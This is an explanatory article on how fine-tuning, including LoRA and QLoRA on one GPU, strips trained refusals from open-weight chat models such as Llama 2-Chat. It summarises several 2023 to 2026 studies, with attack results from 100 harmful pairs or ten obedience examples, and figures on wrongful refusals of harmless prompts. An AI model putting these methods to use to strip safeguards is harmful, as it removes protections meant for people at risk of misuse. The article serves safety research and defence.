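# Removing refusals from open-weight chat models by cheap fine-tuning

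## Trained refusals and downloadable weights

Developers usually train chat models, such as ChatGPT or Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, to decline some requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. Refusal removal means changing a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that it stops declining. It became a research subject in October 2023, when several groups showed that anyone who had downloaded Llama 2-Chat could remove its refusals with a short training run costing less than $200, and that the altered model kept nearly all of its general ability. The results matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

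### Weights, base models and chat models

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. The "70B" in the name of the largest Llama 2 model means that it has 70 billion weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these numbers whenever the model makes a mistake. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because someone who has the weights file, standard software and a large enough computer can run it without asking anybody.

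Developers build a chat model in two steps. In the first, pre-training, the network learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This produces a base model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta used 2 trillion tokens of text for pre-training and 3.3 million hours of processor time across the whole model family. A base model has learned only to continue text and has not been trained to decline requests. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write five more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

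The second step, post-training, turns the base model into a chat model. It needs far less computing power than the first step but far more human labour. During post-training, the model learns to treat a message as an instruction and reply to it, and it usually also learns to refuse some requests. Developers in 2026 still work in this order, though they have added newer kinds of post-training, such as rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics.

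### One loss for answering and for refusing

The plainest tool of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects pairs, each made of a prompt and the answer wanted, and adjusts the weights until the model is likely to produce those answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective like this:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\; \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

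Here $\theta$ is the starting weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that training makes to them. In example $i$ of $m$, $s_i$ is the system prompt (a standing instruction that the developer places before the conversation), $u_i$ is the user's message, and $a_i$ is the wanted answer. The probability that the altered model gives exactly the answer $a_i$ after $s_i$ and $u_i$ is $p$. The sum is the loss, and training adjusts $\Delta\theta$ to make it small.

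A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. In an invented example, a chat model responding to a harmful request gives a probability of 0.95 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.001 to a token that opens a compliant answer. If the training pair contains the refusal, its first token adds about 0.05 to the loss, leaving little to learn. If the pair contains the compliant answer, its first token adds about 6.9, and training changes the weights to make that token more likely.

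The formula has no term for harm, so training makes the model more likely to give whatever answer is in the $a_i$ position. Touvron and colleagues print two sample pairs from Meta's training data. In one, an annotator wrote a poem about the first ten chemical elements, and in the other, an annotator politely refused a request for a brutal, profane roast. Meta trained on both in the same way, computing the loss on only the answer's tokens. If the second annotator had written the roast, the same procedure would have trained the model to write roasts.

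### How Meta taught Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with an unusually full account of its training. The company had chosen not to remove toxic text from the pre-training data. A classifier rated about 0.2 percent of the documents as probably toxic. Touvron and colleagues say they left them in because a model that has seen hate speech can help to detect it, and because models with less filtered pre-training data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe later. The choice was defensible, but it meant that the chat model's safety depended on post-training, which Meta carried out in three stages.

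The first was supervised fine-tuning on safe examples. Annotators wrote adversarial prompts, designed to draw out unsafe answers, and then wrote the answers the model should give instead. Meta's guidelines sorted the prompts by topic (crime, hateful or self-destructive behaviour, unqualified medical or legal advice) and by trick, such as role play, a false premise or deliberate misspelling. Meta added these pairs to its general supervised set, which it stopped expanding at 27,540 examples. After only a few thousand safety demonstrations, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and Meta moved on to the next step.

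Next came reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers where before they had written them. Annotators composed a prompt likely to provoke something unsafe, looked at the model's answers and picked the safest. From these choices Meta trained a safety reward model, a copy of the chat model altered to put out a single score. Its basic loss was

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\right)$$

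where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the answer that the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. Meta trained a separate reward model for helpfulness, because the two aims can conflict: a clear explanation of how to run a swindle is helpful and unsafe. The two reward models drew on about 1.4 million comparisons that Meta had collected, plus public data. During training the safety score took priority on prompts that Meta had tagged as risky, and on any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15.

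The chat model then learned from these scores by two methods. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest, much as if an annotator had written it. The other method, proximal policy optimisation, directly adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting behaviour. Meta used only rejection sampling for the first four of five rounds. It ran the sampling only on the 70B model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the 70B's best answers. Much of what is called reinforcement learning here is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning on answers chosen by the reward model.

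The third stage, safety context distillation, used the supervised loss directly. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt, collected the safer answer that resulted, and fine-tuned the model to give that answer to the prompt alone. On prompts the model already handled well, this method could produce vague expressions of concern, so Meta kept a distilled answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

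To measure the effect of the quantity of safety data, Meta also trained six versions of the model, each with about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and between none and all of its roughly 0.1 million safety samples. Safety scores rose with the share of safety data, while average helpfulness scores stayed level. One of the printed examples asks for jokes for a comedy roast. The versions with up to 10 percent of the safety data supply them, the 25 percent version declines but then offers some milder ones, and the versions with 50 percent or more only decline. More safety data made the model refuse more readily, which did not always improve its answers. On 210 harmless prompts worded to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for the sweet called Christmas crack, wrongful refusals rose from 15 to 27 percent as the safety data grew. On ordinary prompts they stayed at about 0.05 percent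 or below.

Alongside the training, more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, took part in red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults). Over several rounds on the 7B model, the number of prompts that drew a violating answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) mistakenly attaches the figure of 350 to the supervised stage.

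### How well it worked

Meta's final test used about 2,000 adversarial prompts, some of them whole conversations. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if a majority gave it a 1 or a 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than those of the other chat models tested, including ChatGPT. Falcon came closest. It and the 34B version of Llama 2-Chat each had a violation rate of about 4 percent, but Falcon's was low partly because its answers were only one or two sentences long, and raters found it much less useful. The difference between the base and chat models is clearest in an automatic test for toxic language, where the 70B base model produced toxic text in 24.6 percent of cases and the 70B chat model in 0.01 percent.

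Touvron and colleagues caution that the content standards behind their human ratings probably favoured their own models. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta also ran all these evaluations with a safety prompt, a paragraph telling the model to be helpful and harmless. Some of the measured safety therefore came from the prompt, which anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out. It is hard to tell from Meta's figures how much. The training clearly worked, though, since the 13B chat model refused 99 percent of the 520 harmful instructions that Gade and colleagues gave it.

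### What is left after a download

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can stop a harmful exchange at several points. It can screen the user's message before the model receives it, by keyword or with a second language model, and screen the answer before the user sees it. Both checks run in software around the model. If someone finds a new weakness, the company can patch the model or withdraw it, and the change reaches every user at once.

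Once a company publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on machines the company does not control. The company's filters are separate programs, so users can avoid them by not installing them. Meta released Llama 2 with sample code for checking inputs and outputs, a licence and an acceptable use policy, but the code runs only if users choose to run it, and the licence deters only those who fear a lawsuit. This was still true three years later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes external safety tools as worth releasing with a model but trivial for users to disable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about content filters.

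The refusals trained into the weights are the only remaining safeguard, according to Gade and colleagues. They are hard to depend on because the new owner can edit the weights. Meta trained the refusals largely by fine-tuning on chosen answers, and the owner of a copy can fine-tune on other answers with the same loss and widely available software. In the summer of 2023, it was an open question whether this would work cheaply, since undoing about 100,000 safety samples and five rounds of reinforcement learning might have taken a similar amount of effort.

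Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) stress in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that nobody can recall a published model that later turns out to be open to serious misuse. (LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a fine-tuning method that needs comparatively little memory.) A developer may publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it, since, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, the correction reaches only those who decide to adopt it.

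Meta also published the Llama 2 base models, in the same 7B, 13B and 70B sizes as the chat models. These had no safety training, and Touvron and colleagues warned that developers should deploy them only after adding a good deal of it. A person who wanted a Llama 2 without refusals could therefore train a base model to converse, using data that contained no refusals. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, explain that the chat model is still the more tempting target because it already follows instructions, so removing its refusals produces a working assistant at once. The base models limit how much one can blame on weak refusals, because people could still have downloaded them even if Meta had made Llama 2-Chat's refusals impossible to remove.

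Meta was not naive about bad intentions. Its paper mentions users who might seek information on bioterrorism or cybercrime, and the company held back the 34B models because it had not had time to red-team them sufficiently. But its red-teamers attacked by writing prompts, and its raters judged the answers of a model whose weights were as Meta had left them. As Lermen and colleagues observe, the paper describes the safety training in detail and never discusses fine-tuning meant to undo it. Four papers took up that omission within about three months of the release:

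- Early October 2023: *Shadow Alignment*, by Yang and colleagues
- Early October 2023: *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi and colleagues
- End of October 2023: *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, by Lermen and colleagues
- End of October 2023: *BadLlama*, by Gade and colleagues

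## Low-rank adapters and training on one GPU

All four papers used further training on chosen answers, but they differed in how much of the model that training could change. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight. For a 70-billion-weight model, that takes more memory than eight large GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train language models) had between them in 2023. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. At least two of the four results did not depend on LoRA, though the paper on the largest model has it in its title.

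### A thin correction to a frozen matrix

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns takes in a list of $k$ numbers, $x$, and puts out a list of $d$ numbers, $Wx$. Full-parameter fine-tuning adds to $W$ a correction of the same size, so every fine-tuned copy takes up as much disk space as the original. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, that meant 350 GB per copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze $W$ and build the correction from two much thinner matrices:

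$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Here $h$ is the new output, $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, and $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The person running the training picks the rank $r$, which is usually far smaller than $d$ or $k$.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent, meaning that no combination of the others produces them. The simplest case is $r = 1$, where $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row:

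$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is twice the first, and in any rank-1 matrix every row is a multiple of one row. When a rank-1 correction is applied to an input $x$, $Ax$ is a single number that measures how far $x$ points in one direction, and $B$ adds that multiple of a fixed pattern to the output. A rank-8 correction has eight of these pairs. It can be as strong as any other correction, but it responds to only eight directions in the input. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a few directions. On their tasks, a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3, whose matrices allow a rank of 12,288.

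$A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. $B$ can still train because its gradient depends on $Ax$, which is not zero. The gradient for $A$ depends on $B$, so $A$ changes only after $B$ has. If both started at zero, neither would ever change. The loss is the same as in any supervised fine-tuning, and LoRA only limits which changes to the model can reduce it.

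After training, the owner can keep $A$ and $B$ in a separate file, called the adapter, or add $BA$ to $W$. Adding $BA$ gives an ordinary model that is no larger or slower than the original. Subtracting it restores the old weights.

A full correction has $dk$ numbers, while the two thin matrices together have $r(d + k)$, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. In a hypothetical example, an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67.1 million weights, and a rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × 16,384 = 131,072, or about 0.2 percent as many.

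### Where the memory goes

A GPU works fast only on data that fits in its own memory, and the GPUs that Yang and colleagues used hold 80 GB each. A weight stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so 70 billion weights take up 140 GB. They take up 70 GB at 8 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of a Llama model with 65 billion weights takes more than 780 GB of GPU memory, which works out at 12 bytes per weight. A common breakdown is two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient (the correction computed from the latest examples) and eight for two running averages, of the gradient and of its square, which the standard training algorithm keeps for every weight it trains. At the same rate, a 70-billion-weight model needs 840 GB, or eleven 80 GB GPUs, and a 13-billion-weight model needs 156 GB.

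LoRA needs gradients and averages only for the adapter's weights. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of the frozen weights at 16 bits. Training also ran about 25 percent faster. But the frozen weights of a 70-billion-weight model would fill 140 GB, too much for an 80 GB GPU. Fitting such a model on one GPU also required quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

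The basic method is to divide a group of weights by the largest of them, round each result to the nearest allowed level, and store the level with the divisor. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.5 and the levels run from −127 to 127, as they do at 8 bits. A weight of 0.2 becomes 50.8, which rounds to 51 and converts back to 0.2008. At 4 bits there are only 16 levels, so the errors are larger, and a single huge weight would push all the others into the few levels near zero. Dettmers and colleagues therefore gave every 64 weights their own divisor. They also placed the levels closer together near zero, because trained weights follow a bell curve centered there. They quantized the divisors too, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-weight model.

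Quantized weights are hard to train directly because one training step usually changes a weight by much less than the gap between two levels, so rounding would erase the change. LoRA avoids this problem by keeping those weights frozen and training only the adapter. QLoRA combines quantization with LoRA. It converts each matrix back to 16 bits only while using it, and passes the corrections through it to the adapter, which stays at 16 bits throughout. This reduced the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-weight model to under 48 GB. In a 7-billion-weight model, the frozen part took about 5,000 MB and the adapter 26 MB, so a larger adapter would have needed little extra memory. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of quality compared with full-parameter fine-tuning at 16 bits, provided that all the large matrices in each layer had adapters.

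A run needs at least enough memory to hold the model's weights, and some runs need much more. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of models for finance, measured about 43 GB for Llama 3 70B at 4 bits, close to the calculated size of the weights, but more than 170 GB at 8 bits. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-weight model needs 70 to 80 GB at 8 bits and at least 35 GB at 4 bits.

### Which demonstrations used LoRA

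Dettmers and colleagues published QLoRA in May 2023, two months before Meta released Llama 2, so all four groups could have used it.

| Study | Open-weight models altered | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight chat models of 7B and 13B | All |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | All in the main runs; LoRA in an appendix |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B; Mixtral | LoRA adapters on frozen, quantized weights (8 bits for the Llama 2-Chat models) |
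| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Accounts conflict |

Yang and colleagues had a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs and left the largest Llama model for future work because of their hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model takes about 840 GB of memory, and they had 640 GB. Workarounds such as moving part of the data to slower memory make training take longer. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B model on one GPU.

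It is unclear whether BadLlama was trained with LoRA. Gade and colleagues write that training it cost less than $200 "even without any" parameter-efficient technique, a category that includes LoRA. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, a follow-up from the same organisation, Palisade Research, describes the same work as 8-bit QLoRA and says that it took tens of hours. Outsiders cannot check because Gade and colleagues withheld their training method. At the price they quote, $200 buys about 130 hours of GPU time, which could cover either method on a model of this size. The original paper was written closer to the time of the training, but Volkov had the BadLlama training data and presumably knew the people who had used it. It is safest not to count BadLlama as evidence for either method.

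### Does LoRA lose more safety or less?

The experiments do not show that LoRA disturbs safety training any less than full-parameter fine-tuning does, even though it trains far fewer weights.

Qi and colleagues compared full-parameter fine-tuning with LoRA on Llama 2-Chat 7B in an appendix. They gave each altered model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the rate was 80.0 percent with full-parameter fine-tuning and 80.6 percent with LoRA, a difference of two answers. Training on ten examples that cast the model as an obedient servant gave 72.1 percent with full-parameter fine-tuning and 67.3 percent with LoRA. Training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful purpose, gave 16.1 percent with full-parameter fine-tuning and 25.2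 percent with LoRA.

The appendix also covers two other methods that train few weights, LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning, which train small added inputs to the model's layers. They were weaker on the harmful examples, at 67.6 and 42.4 percent, and much weaker on the obedience examples, at 13.9 and 0 percent. On Alpaca they did about as much damage as LoRA. Training few weights therefore does not guarantee that refusals will be easy to remove, nor does it prevent fine-tuning from removing them by accident.

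The gap on Alpaca may be due to differences in training settings as much as to LoRA. Qi and colleagues used each method's officially recommended settings for Alpaca, whereas for the two deliberate attacks they searched for the settings that worked best with each parameter-efficient method.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) also found that LoRA weakened refusals more than full-parameter fine-tuning when nobody intended harm. It compared LoRA and full-parameter versions of LLaVA, a family of models that developers made by fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna to handle images. Both versions were trained on the same data. The 7B model failed to refuse 3.3 percent of harmful text instructions before the image training, 6.5 percent after full-parameter fine-tuning and 10.6 percent after LoRA. For the 13B model, the figures were 0.4, 2.1 and 4.4 percent.

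Zong and colleagues attribute the gap to LoRA learning more readily from a small number of examples. The training data contained some harmful material, and an automatic filter flagged 247 samples. After they removed the harmful material they had found and trained again, the gap on this test nearly closed for the 7B model, at 5.8 percent for full-parameter fine-tuning and 6.0 percent for LoRA, and it reversed for the 13B model. This fits their explanation, but the differences are a few percentage points, and the 13B LoRA model was still less safe than the full-parameter one on a second set of unsafe questions.

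Newer results are mixed. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B lost more of its safety with LoRA than with full-parameter fine-tuning. But LoRA results depend heavily on the training settings. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that changing one setting raised the average success of a LoRA attack on an otherwise undefended model from 1.3 to 67.5 percent. A comparison that tries each method at only one setting can easily reflect the choice of setting rather than a difference between the methods.

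The best comparison so far of full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which altered 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights. For each pairing of model and method, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Full-parameter fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing the harmful answers were.

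When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost ability and chose configurations for harmfulness alone, full-parameter fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 percent to 18 percent. The resulting model no longer refuses, but it would be of little use because it has lost so much ability.

The two methods are about equally effective for someone who wants to remove refusals and will try several configurations. It is still unclear whether LoRA does more accidental damage. Qi and colleagues and Zong and colleagues both found that it did, but neither ran a similar search over configurations for fine-tuning on harmless data.

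### A smaller machine and a smaller file

LoRA reduced the hardware needed to remove refusals. Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues had already removed them without it some weeks before the 70B result appeared. QLoRA let anyone who could rent one large GPU fine-tune Llama 2 70B, the most capable open-weight model at its release. In 2026 Hossain and colleagues also used LoRA to test models too large for their main experiment. Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 on their scale, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86.

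*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that LoRA on a single layer was enough to undo the safeguards of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. However small the adapter, the frozen weights still have to fit in memory, and a model with a trillion weights would fill 500 GB even at 4 bits.

LoRA also made the files from fine-tuning small enough to share easily. Hu and colleagues cut the size of the file saved for each GPT-3 task from 350 GB to 35 MB. The rank-8 adapter that *FinLoRA* lists for Llama 3 70B has about 22 million weights and takes up about 45 MB at 16 bits per weight, less than a thousandth of the model's size. Lermen and colleagues compare adapters to software plug-ins, since someone who already has the model can download the small file and add it without doing any training.

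The same methods also work for other kinds of fine-tuning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes using LoRA to add safety training to models built for step-by-step reasoning without making them reason worse.

LoRA's popularity has also shaped how people test defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) calls it the most common and practical setting for fine-tuning open-weight models and uses it in most of its experiments, with a separate check against full-parameter fine-tuning. That check is needed because an attacker with enough GPU memory can pick a higher rank or train every weight. Lermen and colleagues suggested, as a modest goal for future research, a guarantee that a model's refusals would survive LoRA up to a certain rank. Such a guarantee would not cover higher ranks, where LoRA comes closer to full-parameter fine-tuning.

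## Attacks with ten to a hundred examples

The first two of the four papers appeared a day apart in early October 2023. They reached much the same conclusion by very different methods, according to the Interconnects newsletter article *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*. Yang and colleagues used 100 examples to undo the effect of Meta's roughly 100,000 safety samples, and Qi and colleagues undid much of it with ten.

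### Shadow alignment

Yang and colleagues call their attack shadow alignment. To show that the training data costs almost nothing, they had language models write it. One model wrote questions about uses that OpenAI's policy forbids, and an older model answered them. The researchers kept 100 varied pairs of questions and answers and checked them by hand.

The policy's 13 categories range from malware and hate speech to unqualified financial advice. The researchers left three of them (illegal activity, hate speech and malware) out of the training data and drew all 200 test questions from them. If the training had only taught a model to answer questions on the topics it covered, the model would still have refused the test questions. The training and test topics overlap somewhat, since fraud, one of the other ten categories, is also an illegal activity, but the test is still stricter than one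 with new questions on the training topics.

For each model, the researchers collected three sets of answers and averaged the results. They first sorted the answers using simple rules, and people checked the rest, because models sometimes opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. The violation rate is the share of the 200 questions that a model answered when it should have refused. The eight models came from five organisations: Meta, the Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon), the Shanghai AI Laboratory (InternLM), Baichuan, and the Large Model Systems Organization (Vicuna). The table also gives each model's average score on six tests of general ability.

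| Model | Safety samples, as listed in the paper | Violation rate before → after (%) | Average ability before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 100,000 | 0.0 → 98.5 | 47.2 → 47.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 100,000 | 0.0 → 99.5 | 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Falcon 7B | Unknown | 25.5 → 99.0 | 35.0 → 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B | 70,000 | 14.0 → 99.0 | 46.2 → 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 200,000 | 18.0 → 98.0 | 49.1 → 48.4 |
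| Baichuan 2 13B | 200,000 | 19.0 → 99.5 | 57.1 → 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 125,000 | 18.0 → 99.5 | 49.5 → 48.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 125,000 | 8.0 → 98.5 | 55.1 → 55.0 |

Before training, Llama 2-Chat refused all 200 questions, while Falcon answered about a quarter of them. After training, all eight models were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. Baichuan's 200,000 safety samples seem to have given it no more resistance than InternLM's 70,000, but the experiment could not have detected a modest difference, because 100 pairs pushed every model close to the maximum. A run with fewer pairs might have separated them. The researchers varied the number of pairs only on Llama 2-Chat 13B, where 50 gave a violation rate of 93.0 percent, 100 gave 99.5 percent, and 500 or more gave 100 percent. With the total held at 100 pairs, training on ten subject categories made the answers only slightly more harmful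 than training on two.

A model can stop refusing and still give harmless answers, so two annotators also rated the altered 13B Llama's answers for harm. They put 76 percent in the worst of five grades and 18 percent in the second worst.

Yang and colleagues report that training took one GPU hour. If that figure adds up the time of all eight GPUs in their machine, the run lasted seven or eight minutes. At the rental price that Gade and colleagues quote for BadLlama, a GPU hour costs about $1.50. But full-parameter fine-tuning of the 13B models would have needed more than one of those GPUs.

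Yang and colleagues presented a later version of the work at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. That version covers nine models from six organisations. The added model is ChatGPT-3.5, which is not open-weight.

### Ability, other languages and longer conversations

The six ability tests cover general knowledge, school mathematics, reasoning, reading comprehension, common sense and question answering in several languages. No model's average fell by more than 1.0 point, and InternLM's rose by 2.6. Scores on individual tests changed more, with Baichuan 2 7B gaining about eight points on reasoning and losing about six on common sense. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gains appeared because safety training had been holding back some ability. That is possible, but the gains are weak evidence for it because scores on other tests fell by similar amounts.

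The original and altered models showed no obvious difference on everyday instructions when judged by GPT-4 and a separate reward model. However, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model gives truthful answers, fell as the number of harmful training examples grew.

All the training pairs were in English. To see whether the effect reached other languages, the researchers put the 200 test questions through Google Translate and gave them to the two 13B models from Meta and Baichuan:

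| Model | Chinese, before → after (%) | French, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 19.5 → 98.5 | 19.0 → 92.5 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 7.0 → 88.0 | 17.5 → 97.0 |

Before the attack, Llama 2-Chat refused all of these questions in English but answered about a fifth of them in Chinese and French. Its refusals therefore carried over to other languages less completely than its compliance did after the attack. Some of the difference may come from the machine translation, which can obscure a question's meaning.

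Each training example was also a single question and answer. Two annotators took 30 questions that the altered model had answered harmfully and continued each conversation. The model's second answer was harmful too in 28 of the 30. The share fell slightly by the third and fourth turns, where the test ended because of the model's limited context length. Yang and colleagues guess that the model learned to hold a conversation during its original chat training and that the attack's effect carried over to longer conversations.

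### Ten examples and five steps

Companies were encouraging customers to fine-tune chat models for their own purposes, and Qi and colleagues asked the broader question of how this affected safety, whatever the customer intended. They fine-tuned on openly harmful examples, examples that taught obedience without any harmful content, and ordinary instruction data. Their open-weight model was Llama 2-Chat 7B, which they trained following Meta's own fine-tuning guide.

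Their test has 30 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, which they took from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 received the relevant policy along with each request and answer, and then gave its score from 1 to 5. To check this judge, the researchers scored 400 answers themselves. On the simpler question of whether an answer was harmful or not, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

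The openly harmful examples came from a public collection of red-teaming conversations. With ten of them, the harmfulness rate of Llama 2-Chat 7B rose from 0.3 percent to 50.0 percent, or from 1 to 165 of 330 answers. The training took five gradient steps, or updates to the weights. The rate reached 80.3 percent with 50 examples and was essentially unchanged, at 80.0 percent, with 100.

The model was tested before and after training with the same system prompt, which contained an instruction to do what the user asked. With this prompt, the original model gave only one answer with the worst score, so the rise must come from the training and not the prompt.

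Qi and colleagues tested on requests that were not in the training data, but unlike Yang and colleagues, they did not keep whole categories out of training. Their result is therefore weaker evidence that the effect spreads to new kinds of request. Their 80.0 percent counts only answers with the worst score, not every failure to refuse, so it is not comparable with the 98.5 percent that Yang and colleagues report for the same model.

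Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. OpenAI hosted the model and let customers fine-tune it through its service without access to the weights.

The ten obedience examples raised Llama 2-Chat's harmfulness rate from zero to 72.1 percent, more than the ten harmful examples did. The moderation tools that the researchers tried flagged none of the obedience examples. This is a serious problem for a company that screens its customers' training data, but it changes little for open-weight models, because nobody screens the data that people use on their own machines. The result still shows that a model can learn to comply with harmful requests without seeing any harmful answers.

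Qi and colleagues tested general abilities only in the altered versions of GPT-3.5. They found the Llama answers fluent and to the point, and an answer could earn a 5 only if it fulfilled the request, but it was Yang and colleagues who measured evidence that an altered open-weight model keeps its abilities.

### Losing refusals by accident

The obedience examples were still an attack. Qi and colleagues then trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on data that people use every day, with Meta's recommended settings and a single pass through each dataset:

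- **Alpaca**, about 50,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model: the harmfulness rate rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent.
- **Dolly**, nearly 15,000 examples by employees of the software company Databricks: from 0.6 to 12.1 percent.
- **LLaVA-Instruct**, 80,000 examples for teaching a language model to discuss images: from 0 to 18.8 percent.

Before training, the researchers removed about 1,900 safety-related samples from Alpaca and nearly 400 from Dolly to imitate a developer who takes no precautions. But a developer who downloaded either dataset as published would have trained on some of those samples, so the rates may overstate what happened in practice.

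The training settings made a large difference. Under the most aggressive settings tested, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate to 46.4 percent. Longer training did not raise the rate, which was 16.7 percent after three passes and 13.0 percent after five. The choice of questions also mattered. The Alpaca-trained model complied with only 5.2 percent of a public set of 520 harmful instructions, as measured by a search for stock refusal phrases. Refusals were consistently more fragile on some subjects, including malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered these subjects less thoroughly, but they allow that the pre-training text may be the cause.

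An accidental loss of this size leaves most refusals intact, so the resulting model would be of little use to someone who wanted one that never refused. The loss is dangerous because nobody is looking for it. Qi and colleagues give the example of an education company that fine-tunes a chat model into a tutor for schoolchildren and assumes the original safety training still holds.

Harmless fine-tuning may weaken refusals because the model forgets its safety training as it learns something else, or because training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. *DataShield* (2026) supports something closer to the second explanation. It reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's ability to recognise harmful requests intact but makes the model more compliant in general.

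### Accidental loss in newer models

Other researchers have since found the same effect with different data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after training on mathematics problems, film-review sentiment or code. Both models date from 2023, however, and results on more recent models are less consistent. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training on ordinary harmless instruction data left refusals largely in place on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

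The most careful study of the question is *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026). They point out that earlier studies chose their training settings more or less arbitrarily, whereas a real developer keeps whichever version performs best on the task. So they trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions. They tried several LoRA settings for each model and measured accuracy and safety over five passes through the training data. Their safety test had 1,840 harmful questions from several public sets, and their main judge was Llama Guard 3, a model Meta trained to classify unsafe text.

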